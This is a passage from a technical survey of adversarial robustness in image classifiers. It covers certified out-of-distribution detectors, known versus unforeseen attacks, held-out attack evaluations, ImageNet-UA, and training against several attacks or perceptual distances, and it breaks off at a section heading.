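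The guarantees also held for OOD datasets that GOOD had not been trained on, and accuracy on normal images hardly fell, even on CIFAR-10. Certified classifiers usually lose much more accuracy. GOOD likely loses less because it only has to certify low confidence on outliers, not the correct label around every normal image.

*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) separates the two jobs. Its method, ProoD, trains a certified network to judge whether an input is normal and leaves the labels to an ordinary classifier. If the certified network gives a probability q that the input is normal, the system's confidence in class k, out of K classes, is

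$$q\,p_k(x) + \frac{1-q}{K}.$$

If there are ten classes and q is proven to stay below 0.1, an attacker who fools only the classifier cannot raise the confidence above 0.19, however certain the classifier becomes.

Karunanayake and colleagues list results for both methods at an l-infinity budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. GOOD had an AUROC of 68.6% under attack and a guaranteed minimum of 67.8%, while ProoD had 49.9% and 49.0%. A stronger attack could therefore lower either AUROC by less than one percentage point. The two methods may have been trained on different data, so these figures do not show which is better.

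These guarantees cover OOD images that an attacker wants accepted, but not normal images that an attacker wants rejected. They are also limited to l-infinity changes. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* found that GOOD and ACET were significantly vulnerable to affine changes, such as rotating or stretching an image.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

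SaGD, a sharpness-aware method by Li, Chang and Chen, uses no outliers. It trains a network to place images of the same class close together on two curved surfaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space. The detector scores a new image by the distance from its features to those of the k-th nearest training image.

Adversarial training tends to leave the loss sharp, meaning that it rises steeply when the network's parameters change slightly, and this makes training less stable. SaGD therefore looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. Ignoring the curved surfaces, the objective is

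$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\nu\|\leq\rho} L(\theta+\nu),$$

where ν is a change to the parameters instead of to the input. The training images are altered with an attack called Jitter, which rescales the logits and adds noise to the loss.

Li, Chang and Chen tested the method on six OOD datasets, both without an attack and under five attacks at 8/255. The table shows the average over these six conditions.

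| Training data | Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ATD | 42.6% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SaGD | 27.7% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATD | 67.6% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | SaGD | 49.9% | 87.6% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the benefit came from adversarial training. The FPR95 was 73.4% without adversarial training and 32.4% without the search for flat regions. The choice of attack in training also mattered, as the FPR95 was 78.7% when projected gradient descent replaced Jitter.

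These tests probably did not measure the worst case for the detector. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's FPR95 was 50.9% without an attack and 48.3% under projected gradient descent, so the attack made detection slightly easier. One of the other attacks did not change ATD's results at all. An attack that targeted the detector's own score should make detection harder. The paper does not state that its attacks targeted the score, and the results look more like those of attacks on a classifier, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues had found to be a weak test.

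*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a defence that can be added to an existing detector without retraining the network. ROSS makes 25 noisy copies of an input and computes the detector's score for each. It then takes the median score m and the median absolute deviation d, which measures how widely the scores vary. The idea is that scores for normal inputs are usually more stable under noise.

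Stability alone is not enough, because some very unfamiliar images have scores that are consistently low. ROSS therefore rewards stability only if m is above a threshold s, which 95% of held-out normal images exceed:

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(s,m) + \max(0,\,m-s)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{d}\right).$$

With s = 2 and λ = 0.05, an image with a median of 3 scores 3.5 if d is 0.1 and 3.1 if d is 0.5. An image with a median of 1.5 scores 1.5 however stable it is.

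Stoica and colleagues tested both attacks that lower the scores of normal images and attacks that raise the scores of OOD images, because some earlier defences worked against only one of the two. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a detector called PRO-GEN had an AUROC of 56.0% against the first kind of attack but 10.5% against the second. The best version of ROSS had about 59% against both, which is only slightly better than guessing, and its FPR95 was above 80%. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was below 50%. At the smaller budget of 2/255, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 81%.

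More noise makes ROSS more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. With GEN as the underlying score, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.025 to 0.1 lowered the AUROC from 91.2% to 84.7% when there was no attack. The same change raised the AUROC from 18.9% to 54.3% under the attack on OOD images at 8/255.

In the main tests, the attacks targeted the underlying score instead of the ROSS score. Stoica and colleagues also tried attacking ROSS itself, averaging over its random noise, and found this attack weaker. It used only five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255, so the result doesn't show how well ROSS would withstand a stronger attack. They accept that adversarially trained detectors such as ATOM may withstand stronger attacks, and present ROSS as a first defence that needs little computation. On a graphics card, it increased the time per image from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

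### Which outliers will arrive

Methods that train on outliers assume that those outliers resemble the OOD inputs the system will meet. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that this assumption is usually false, and Karunanayake and colleagues doubt that any collection of outliers could cover everything outside the training distribution.

Hein and colleagues train on noise so that they don't have to choose particular objects. They assume only that the noise almost never produces a real member of the training classes, which is a safe assumption for random pixels. Their networks also became less confident on unrelated image datasets, which were not part of the training data.

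Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test distribution is unknown, and test on datasets other than the one that supplied the outliers. They also report good results with a different source of outliers. The corruption attack is a harder test because ATOM did not train on corrupted outliers. ATOM handled it fairly well on CIFAR-10, but accepted 93% of the corrupted OOD images on CIFAR-100.

ATD's generator is meant to fill the gaps between real outliers, but the method still needs some real outliers and uses a set of house-number images to choose the best discriminator. SaGD and ROSS avoid the assumption in training by using no outliers.

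The same problem remains in testing, even for methods that train without outliers. Testers usually take OOD images from a few public datasets and alter them slightly, but an attacker can also choose which image to start from. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* comes closer to such an attack by searching generated and transformed images for those the detector scores as most normal. Karunanayake and colleagues report that ATOM's AUROC was 69.4% under this kind of search.

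### Robust classifiers on shifted data

A detector should let through a stop sign photographed in fog, so the classifier still has to withstand attacks on such images. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust classifiers by attacking images after 23 natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs and common corruptions. The benchmark uses "OOD" only for covariate shift, where the images change but the classes stay the same.

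Robust accuracy fell severely on the shifted images. Models with higher robust accuracy on the original images generally had higher robust accuracy on the shifted ones too, and the relationship was strong and linear. The benchmark paper predicted from this trend that existing methods were unlikely to become highly robust on shifted data, however much they improved on the original test images. A robust accuracy from RobustBench can therefore help to choose between models, but it overstates how well the chosen model will withstand the same attack on foggy images.

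## What makes an attack known or unknown

An attack is known if the defender considered it when building the defence, and unknown otherwise. The label therefore depends on who built the defence and when. Biggio and Roli report that spammers began hiding messages inside attached images in 2005. This attack was unknown to someone designing a text filter in 2004, but known to someone designing one in 2007.

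Researchers cannot run an attack that nobody has thought of, so in experiments on "unknown" attacks they usually withhold a published attack from training. The model's developers know about this attack even though the model was not trained on it.

Some papers call unknown attacks "unseen" or "unforeseen". *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) noted that "unforeseen" had no formal definition. Some papers used it for attacks stronger than those in training, and others for any attack left out of training. Dai and colleagues define it by comparing the perturbation set S used in training with the set T available to the attacker. The attacker is foreseen if S contains all of T, and unforeseen if T contains all of S and more. If a defender trains at a budget of 8/255, an attacker with 4/255 is foreseen and one with 16/255 is unforeseen.

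This definition leaves some cases unclassified. The usual l2 and l-infinity sets for CIFAR-10 each contain changes that the other lacks, so an attacker who switches from one to the other is neither foreseen nor unforeseen, but an attacker who may use both sets is unforeseen.

### What can be new about an attack

The table lists five things a defender may not have anticipated, roughly in order of how hard they are to defend against. The last column assumes the defender has a proof covering the original perturbation set.

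| What is new | Example | Does the proof still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The model on which the attacker built the images | A vision transformer instead of a ResNet | Yes |
| The search algorithm | 1,000 steps instead of 10 | Yes |
| The attacker's goal | Any wrong class instead of "speed limit" | Only if it rules out every wrong class |
| The budget | 16/255 instead of 8/255 | Only to changes within the old budget |
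| The kind of change | Rotating the image instead of altering pixel values | Not in general |

The order is not strict, because a rotation of one degree may do less harm than a doubled budget. A change in the attacker's goal can also be very damaging. ATOM, a detector trained to reject altered outliers, did far worse than guessing when the attacker tried to make it reject normal images.

Most defences have no proof, so even a new algorithm can break them. Dai and colleagues split the difference between training and deployment into two parts. Let L<sub>N</sub>(f) be the average loss of model f when the attacker makes the worst change allowed by perturbation set N, and let L̂<sub>S</sub>(f) be the same average over the training examples, with set S. Then

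$$L_T(f) - \hat{L}_S(f) = \left[L_T(f) - L_S(f)\right] + \left[L_S(f) - \hat{L}_S(f)\right].$$

The first bracket is the extra loss from a different perturbation set, and the second is the extra loss from new images. Both use the worst change in each set, which a real attack may miss. This adds a third gap, between L̂<sub>S</sub>(f) and the loss the defender measures. A new search algorithm can expose this gap without changing the budget, as the longer attack on adversarial logit pairing did.

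### What the attacker knows

An attack can be known or unknown to the defender regardless of how much the attacker knows about the model. Square Attack is a black-box attack, but it is part of AutoAttack, so every defender who tests with AutoAttack knows it. If someone downloads a published model and invents a new way to search for its errors, they have a white-box attack that the defender doesn't know.

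Even a black-box attacker needs some knowledge of the target system. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that monitors what a program does when it runs. Adding code that never executes will not affect this detector, so the attacker must have some idea of which features it uses.

### Signatures, anomalies and the spam arms race

Computer security faced the problem of unknown attacks much earlier. A filter that checks for signatures, which are stored fingerprints of known malicious files or messages, can detect only attacks that someone has already recorded. An anomaly detector, which flags departures from normal activity, needs no examples of an attack, but it raises false alarms about harmless new activity and misses attacks that look normal. Biggio and Roli describe the same trade-off in classifiers that reject inputs far from their training data. Drawing a tighter boundary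 around each class improves security but rejects more legitimate inputs.

A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has had zero days to fix. The flaw may still be of a familiar type. A defender who expects more flaws of that type, without knowing where they are, faces a known unknown. An unknown unknown is a possibility that the defender has not thought of.

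Known and unknown attacks can both arise in the contest between spammers and filter designers. Early spam filters looked for words typical of spam, so spammers misspelled those words and added harmless ones. A filter designer could have expected more misspellings without knowing which ones spammers would use. Moving the message into an image was a bigger change, because text filters did not read images. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracted text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, which made the text hard to extract and gave each copy a different signature. Defenders next trained classifiers on the visual features of spam images.

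Biggio and Roli call this pattern reactive. The attacker studies the defence and devises an attack, and the designer then studies the attack and adds features or retrains. In proactive defence, the designer models possible attackers, simulates their attacks before releasing the system, and develops countermeasures to the attacks that do serious damage. Adversarial training is proactive in this sense.

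A reactive defender cannot stop an attack the first time it appears. Biggio and Roli nevertheless think reacting can be more effective than a purely proactive approach in some applications. Reactive defenders can respond sooner by retraining often and running honeypots, deliberately vulnerable services that collect new spam and malware. A proactive defender may prepare for the wrong attacks. Biggio and Roli warn that real attackers may not pursue the objectives that researchers assign to them, and suggest using observed attacks to correct the simulated ones.

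### Tests on held-out attacks

In *Defense-VAE*, Li and Ji (2018) tested a defence on attacks withheld from training. They trained a network to compress an adversarial image into a short code and reconstruct the clean original from it. A classifier then labels the reconstruction. They used three attacks: the fast gradient sign method, a version of it with a random first step, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small l2 change. Each time, they trained on two attacks and tested on the third. The table averages their results for four classifiers on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images.

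| Attack used in the test | Accuracy when withheld from training | Accuracy when included |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 83.8% | 85.1% |
| The same with a random first step | 84.0% | 84.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 38.3% | 83.6% |

Withholding either version of the fast gradient sign method made little difference, because the other version was still in the training data. When the Carlini–Wagner attack was withheld, the training data contained no similar attack, and accuracy fell by 45 points. Li and Ji then added DeepFool, which they describe as very similar to Carlini–Wagner, to the training data, and accuracy against the withheld Carlini–Wagner attack rose to 81.7%.

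The defence therefore coped with an attack withheld from training when it had trained on a similar one. The experiment does not isolate the effect of a new algorithm, because the Carlini–Wagner attack also uses a different distance metric from the other two attacks. The images and classifiers stayed the same throughout.

A more recent detector, described in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026), did well on a wider range of attacks withheld from training. It compares an image's neighbours in two spaces, one made up of the features that a network computes and the other of pixel values rounded to nearby prime numbers according to a secret pattern. An attack tends to change the two sets of neighbours differently. Kaul and colleagues trained the detector to recognise this difference using examples of two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient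 descent, and then tested it on four others.

| Withheld attack | Detection accuracy | Share of attacked images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.5% | 100% |
| Square Attack | 93.5% | 98% |
| Rotation and shifting | 95.5% | 99% |
| Visible patch | 95% | 100% |

This is a harder test than withholding another l-infinity algorithm, because rotations and patches are different kinds of change. The network used to build the attacks stayed the same. In a separate test, Kaul and colleagues trained on attacks built on one network and tested on attacks built on another. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 98%.

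Feature squeezing, an older detector, scored 94.5% on Square Attack, slightly more than the new detector. It smooths an image and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes by more than a threshold set on clean images. It isn't trained on any attacks, so every attack counts as unknown.

#### New source models and larger budgets

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, defend against transferred attacks by placing a network in front of the classifier to estimate the perturbation and subtract it. They first trained this network only on attacks built on the protected classifier, a ResNet-34. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, average accuracy was 7.2 points lower when the attacks came from ShuffleNet, a network not used in training. The full version trains on attacks from ten networks, which reduced the difference to 1.7 points.

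MAPE trains on two attack algorithms, projected gradient descent and a variant that randomly transforms the image at each step. Liu and colleagues tested it on four others, which they call "unknown types". Its average accuracy against them was 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and 71.4% on Mini-ImageNet, compared with 95.4% and 74.9% on clean images. However, all four were untargeted l-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255, and MAPE had trained on budgets from 4/255 to 12/255, so they were foreseen attacks by the definition of Dai and colleagues.

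MAPE was less accurate against attacks from a less familiar source model. All ten networks used in training were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters across the whole image. When the attacker used a vision transformer, which has a very different design, MAPE's accuracy on Mini-ImageNet was between 64% and 66%, compared with about 70% against attacks from ShuffleNet. The transformer's attacks were weaker against the undefended classifier, so MAPE's accuracy was lower only because they were less like its training examples.

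Liu and colleagues also raised the budget to 24/255 on CIFAR-10. MAPE's accuracy fell significantly only above 16/255, so it withstood budgets somewhat larger than those in training. None of these attackers took the defence into account. When attackers had full access to the defence and took it into account, most attacks reduced accuracy on Mini-ImageNet to below 3%.

### From held-out attacks to unknown ones

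A defender who concludes that a defence will withstand unknown attacks because it withstood held-out ones assumes that the held-out attacks were new to the defence, that the test gave them a fair chance to succeed, and that future attacks will resemble them.

An attack left out of the training data can still influence the design, because researchers can see the results, change the method and test again. Li and Ji chose DeepFool because they already knew that the defence failed against Carlini–Wagner and that DeepFool resembled it. A defender facing an unknown attack would know neither. Once the defence has been changed in this way, the Carlini–Wagner result is no longer evidence about attacks that the designers have not seen.

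Whether the test is fair depends on what the attacker could do. An attack designed without regard to the defence may fail even though a version adapted to it would succeed, as the results for MAPE show. Such a failure is evidence only about attackers who cannot or will not adapt their attack to the defence.

The hardest assumption to check is that future attacks will resemble the held-out ones. Researchers choose from published attacks, which often come with convenient code, and several of these may be variants of one method. Their choice can affect the result considerably. In the main tests, Kaul and colleagues' detector scored at least 95% on 12 of 13 attacks but 85.7% on Gaussian blur, which distorts both of the detector's spaces in similar ways. The held-out test used four attacks and did not include blur.

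Even testing a defence against randomly chosen attacks would provide limited evidence. Suppose half of all future attacks would beat the defence. If a tester could draw four future attacks at random, the defence would still withstand all four about 6% of the time. Attackers also do not choose at random. If each new attack has a 10% chance of beating the defence, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works.

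A tester can strengthen the evidence by withholding whole families of attacks, such as every attack that moves pixels instead of changing their values. It also helps if other people choose the attacks after the designers have finalised the defence, as in the 2017 NIPS competition. Attacks published later come closest to a real test, because the designers could not have adjusted the defence to them. All these tests still cover only attacks that someone has thought of by the time of the test. Interpreting a failed test requires no assumption about future attacks. For example, Defense-VAE's 38.3% shows that the version trained on two attacks did not withstand a third.

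### Learning when the perturbation set is unknown

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies what a defender can guarantee without knowing the perturbation set, which is the set of changes the attacker may make. The defender can still learn from attacks. In the simplest setting, the defender chooses a model from a fixed family, and at least one model in the family withstands every allowed change.

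In one version, the defender faces a live attacker who knows the current model. Whenever an attack succeeds, the defender sees the altered input, learns its correct label and updates the model. Suppose the family contains 1,024 rules. The defender can label each input by a majority vote of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. If the vote is wrong, at least half of those rules were wrong, and the defender discards them. After ten successful attacks, only the robust rule can remain, so the attacker can succeed at most ten times, whatever the perturbation set.

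For a general family of rules, the limit is its Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner of this kind. The limit can be infinite even for simple rules. If each rule accepts numbers up to some cut-off and there are n possible cut-offs, the limit is about log<sub>2</sub> n, which grows without bound as n increases.

This gives reactive defence a mathematical guarantee but does not prevent the first successful attack. Montasser and colleagues also proved that, for sufficiently complex families, some attacks will succeed even if the defender knows the distribution of unaltered inputs perfectly. Several perturbation sets may be consistent with everything the defender has seen, and only further attacks can reveal which is real.

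A defender who wants to learn before deployment needs another source of attacks. Montasser and colleagues first suppose a perfect attack oracle, which either finds an allowed change that fools the current model on a given example or confirms that none exists. The defender then proceeds as follows:

1. Give the oracle the current model and a labelled training example.
2. If the oracle returns a change that fools the model, update the model on the altered example with its correct label.
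3. Go through the training set repeatedly until the oracle can no longer fool the model on any example.

If the Littlestone dimension is finite, this process ends, and with enough training examples the model is very likely to be robust on most new inputs too. But the perturbation set is unknown only in the sense that the learning algorithm isn't given it, since whoever builds the oracle has to specify it.

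When the oracle is imperfect, as with projected gradient descent, Montasser and colleagues guarantee a low error rate only against future attacks from the same algorithm, and only if that algorithm does not adapt over time. They say their methods may not be easy to implement yet, and they knew of no comparable guarantee for ordinary adversarial training.

### Changes that alter the correct answer

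A defender cannot avoid the problem by building a model that withstands every possible change, because that model would have to give the same answer to every input. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a stop sign with one of a yield sign, and a good classifier should then change its answer.

Even a small budget can allow changes that alter which answer is correct. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They also tested an MNIST model that was proven to classify 87% of test images correctly under any l-infinity change of up to 0.4. They looked for changes within this budget that would make people see a different digit.

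An automated method changed the digit people saw in 37% of the images, and altering images by hand changed it in 88%. The model agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples and only 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the model would keep its original answer even after the digit had changed.

One remedy is to require robustness only to changes that preserve the correct label. Specifying these changes by a distance requires one that always places two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With the distance and one labelled example of each class, the defender could classify any new image correctly by finding the nearest example, and would no longer need the model being defended.

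## Defences meant to cover several attacks or unseen ones

Image classifiers have become much more robust to the attacks their developers train them against. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues keeps about 44% accuracy under strong l-infinity attacks at a budget of 8/255. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list of RobustBench results, puts a 2023 model by Peng and colleagues at 71.1%, and newer models may have passed it. That score comes from AutoAttack at the same l-infinity budget, so it does not measure accuracy on images that an attacker has warped, recoloured or changed by more than the budget allows.

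### Average and union accuracy

A defender who tests a model against several attacks can combine the results in two ways. Average accuracy is the mean of the model's accuracies under each attack. Union accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack.

Suppose a tester runs attacks A and B on 100 images. The model withstands A on 60 images and B on 55, and it withstands both on 40. Its average accuracy across the two attacks is 57.5%, and its union accuracy, the share of images on which it withstands both, is 40%. An attacker who picks A or B by tossing a coin succeeds on 42.5% of images on average, while one who can try both on each image succeeds on 60%.

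With the same accuracies of 60% and 55%, the union could be as high as 55% or as low as 15%, depending on how much the failures overlap, so the average does not determine it. Adding an attack to the test can raise the average if the attack is weak, but it can never raise the union.

Average accuracy and union accuracy can differ greatly. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with ordinary l-infinity adversarial training against twelve kinds of attack. Its average accuracy was 48.7% and its union accuracy was 1.3%.

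### ImageNet-UA

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that defenders are not allowed to use in training. The researchers designed eighteen of the nineteen attacks in the enlarged version, which *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also describes.

Each attack applies a visual effect A to an image x, with settings δ that the attacker controls. In the Snow attack, for example, the settings are the intensities of individual snowflakes. The perturbation set is

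$$S_x = \{A(x,\delta) : \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon\},$$

so the budget limits the settings instead of the pixel values. The attacker has white-box access and uses projected gradient descent to find the most harmful settings.

The main score, UA2, is the average accuracy under eight of these at medium strength. The eight attacks include warping the image, pixelating it, overlaying a wood-grain pattern and altering its JPEG encoding. The researchers ran a human study to check that the images kept their meaning at this strength. All figures in the table come from the enlarged version.

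| ImageNet model | Clean accuracy | l-infinity attack at 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, l2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, l-infinity training at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

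Adversarial training helped against unseen attacks, but much less than against the kind of attack used in training. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend l2 training as the baseline because of its higher UA2, but that advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Under that attack, the l2-trained ResNet-50 had 39.7% accuracy and the l-infinity-trained one had 6.9%. Their average accuracies over the other seven attacks were almost equal, at 10.2% and 10.4%. The advantage also disappeared on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark when the researchers trained on a much larger set of generated images.

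General improvements in computer vision also helped. DINOv2, a large model that first learns from unlabelled images, had the highest UA2, 27.7%, without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adding an image-augmentation method called PixMix to l-infinity training at 8/255 raised UA2 from 41.4% to 47.4% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. A model with a high UA2 can still fail completely against one attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large had 0% accuracy under the JPEG attack, so its union accuracy over the eight attacks was also 0%.

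The 2019 version of ImageNet-UA had fewer attacks and used a normalised score, so its scores are not comparable with those from UA2. In tests on the 2019 version, increasing the l-infinity training budget beyond about 8/255 kept raising the score against l-infinity attacks but lowered the average score against the other attacks. Training on l2 and l-infinity attacks together took twice the computation of l2 training and raised the average score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

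MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark, also compares defences across many attacks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues cite it as evidence that methods designed for unforeseen attacks do not reach high robustness across attacks.

### Training on several attacks

If the defender can list the likely attacks, the obvious defence is to train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways of doing this in 2019. In both, the defender runs every attack on every training image. With m images, K attacks and a loss of ℓ<sub>ik</sub> on image i under attack k, the two objectives are

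$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{mK}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_{ik}, \qquad L_{\text{max}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{k}\,\ell_{ik}.$$

If an image has a loss of 0.2 under one attack and 1.4 under another, the average objective uses a loss of 0.8, so the model trains on both versions. The maximum objective uses 1.4, so the model trains only on the version with the higher loss.

Maini, Wong and Kolter's method combines l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks in a single run. At each step, it uses whichever of the three does the most harm, as Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021) explain in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*. They add that training with this method does not generalize to subtle changes that are not limited by a norm.

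Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues compared Tramèr and Boneh's two objectives with a method that uses less computation because it picks one attack at random for each batch of images. They trained and tested on the same four attacks: l2 at 0.5, l-infinity at 8/255, StAdv (which shifts pixels slightly) and ReColor (which changes an image's colours).

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Average | Union | Training time |
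|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum objective | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61 hours |
| Average objective | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 52 hours |
| One random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13 hours |

The average and maximum objectives have almost identical average accuracies, but the maximum objective's union accuracy is about seven points higher and its clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower. The random method performs about as well as the average objective and takes a quarter of the time.

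The defender knew these four attacks. To see whether such training also helps against unseen ones, Kaufmann and colleagues tested a method by Madaan and colleagues in which a second network learns to generate useful training perturbations for several norms. The method's UA2 on CIFAR-10 was 51.1%, compared with 21.4% for the best single-norm baseline. The real gain is probably much smaller, because Kaufmann and colleagues report elsewhere in their paper a UA2 of 45.8% for an l2-trained network of the same design.

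### Training against a perceptual distance

A list of attacks always leaves some out. Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed in 2020, instead tries to cover every change that leaves an image looking similar to a person. It measures similarity with a distance called LPIPS. The defender passes both images through a pre-trained network, rescales the outputs of its layers and takes the l2 distance between them:

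$$d(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 ,$$

where φ(x) stands for the rescaled outputs. Adversarial training then proceeds as usual, except that the attacker may make any change with d(x, x') ≤ ε. Such a set can include small shifts and changes of colour that an l2 or l-infinity budget would exclude.

The results depend heavily on ε. The table gives CIFAR-10 figures from the 2022 paper by Dai and colleagues, who took some of them from Laidlaw and colleagues. The union covers the four attacks listed.

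| Perceptual budget in training | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 1 | StAdv | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.8% | 60.8% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Doubling the budget made the model far more robust to StAdv, but lowered clean accuracy by 15 points and accuracy against each of the norm-bounded attacks by about ten points. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues found that perceptual training achieved a UA2 of 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best l2 or l-infinity training.

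Dai and colleagues object that the perceptual perturbation set contains a large part of the sets used to test the defence, so the test attacks are largely foreseen by their definition. A good result against ReColor may therefore show that the defender trained on a wide enough set, but little about how the defence handles changes outside it.

The model was also vulnerable to perturbations within the set it was trained to resist. It was trained with a perceptual budget of 1, but its accuracy was 9.8% under a stronger perceptual attack with a budget of 0.5. Training on a broad perturbation set gives little protection if the training attack cannot find the most damaging perturbations in it.

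Azizmalayeri and Rohban point out two weaknesses in LPIPS. It relies on a neural network, which adversarial inputs can mislead. The network's layers also respond mainly to the foreground object, so an attacker can change the background without adding much to the LPIPS distance, and training concentrates on such changes.

They replaced LPIPS with the l2 size of the change and used it as a penalty instead of a fixed limit. Their attacker looks for

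$$\max_{\delta}\; \ell(f(x+\delta),y) - \lambda\|\delta\|_2 .$$

With the same schedule of λ for every image, the attack makes larger changes to images the model classifies confidently and almost none to those it already gets badly wrong. On attacks absent from training, average accuracy was 5.9 points higher than the best comparable method's on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points higher on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Azizmalayeri and Rohban adjusted the competing methods to have similar clean accuracy, so the gain did not come simply from sacrificing more accuracy on clean images. The improvement suggests that the benefit of perceptual training came more from using a penalty than from imitating human perception.

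### Variation regularisation

A defender can also keep a familiar training attack and make the model respond less to it. In their 2022 paper, Dai and colleagues showed that a quantity called variation limits the extra loss that a new perturbation set can cause. For a perturbation set N and a network h that turns an image into features, the variation is

$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{u,v \in N(x)} \|h(u)-h(v)\|_2\right].$$

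It measures how far apart an attacker can push the features of two altered versions of the same image. In the main experiments, the features are the logits. For example, if two versions have logits (3, 1) and (1, 2), the distance between them is √5, or about 2.24.

Let S be the set used in training and T a larger set that the attacker uses. If the loss and the layers after h cannot change faster than some fixed rate, then

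$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \leq c\,V(h,T),$$

where c depends on that rate. The defender does not know T and so cannot measure V(h, T). The method relies on the further assumption that a model with little variation on S also has little on T.

A linear model with one output, w·x, is a simple example of this. Under an l-infinity budget of ε, its variation is 2ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Doubling the budget doubles the variation, so a defender who halves the variation at 8/255 also halves it at 16/255. Dai and colleagues proved a similar result for linear features and combinations of different norms. For neural networks they have only experimental evidence. In 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 models, variation on the larger set stayed below a modest multiple of variation on the smaller one. The assumption fails if S contains only the unaltered image, because every model then has zero variation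 on S.

The defender adds the variation to the adversarial training loss, with a weight λ:

$$\min_f\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \ell(f(x'),y_i) + \lambda \max_{x',x'' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\right].$$

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the attacker may use the training attack, StAdv, ReColor, l-infinity changes of up to 12/255 and l2 changes of up to 1.

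| Training | Clean | Training attack | Training attack or StAdv | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| The same with variation penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| l2, 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| The same with variation penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

With l-infinity training, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by about ten points and raised union accuracy by ten. With l2 training, it raised union accuracy by a similar amount but lowered clean accuracy by only about three points. Neither model classified more than about one image in eight correctly under every attack.

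The penalty worked better with perceptual training. At a perceptual budget of 0.5, it raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%. Doubling the perceptual budget had given a similar union accuracy but lowered clean accuracy ten times as much. However, the penalty also reduced accuracy under the l-infinity attack from 38.8% to 31.4%.

Dai and colleagues used AutoAttack for the l2 and l-infinity tests in the table above. For StAdv they used the published attack, which nobody had adapted to the penalty, and the largest gains appeared on this attack. They acknowledge that their theoretical bound can be too loose to predict the loss under an unforeseen attack.

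### Continual robust training

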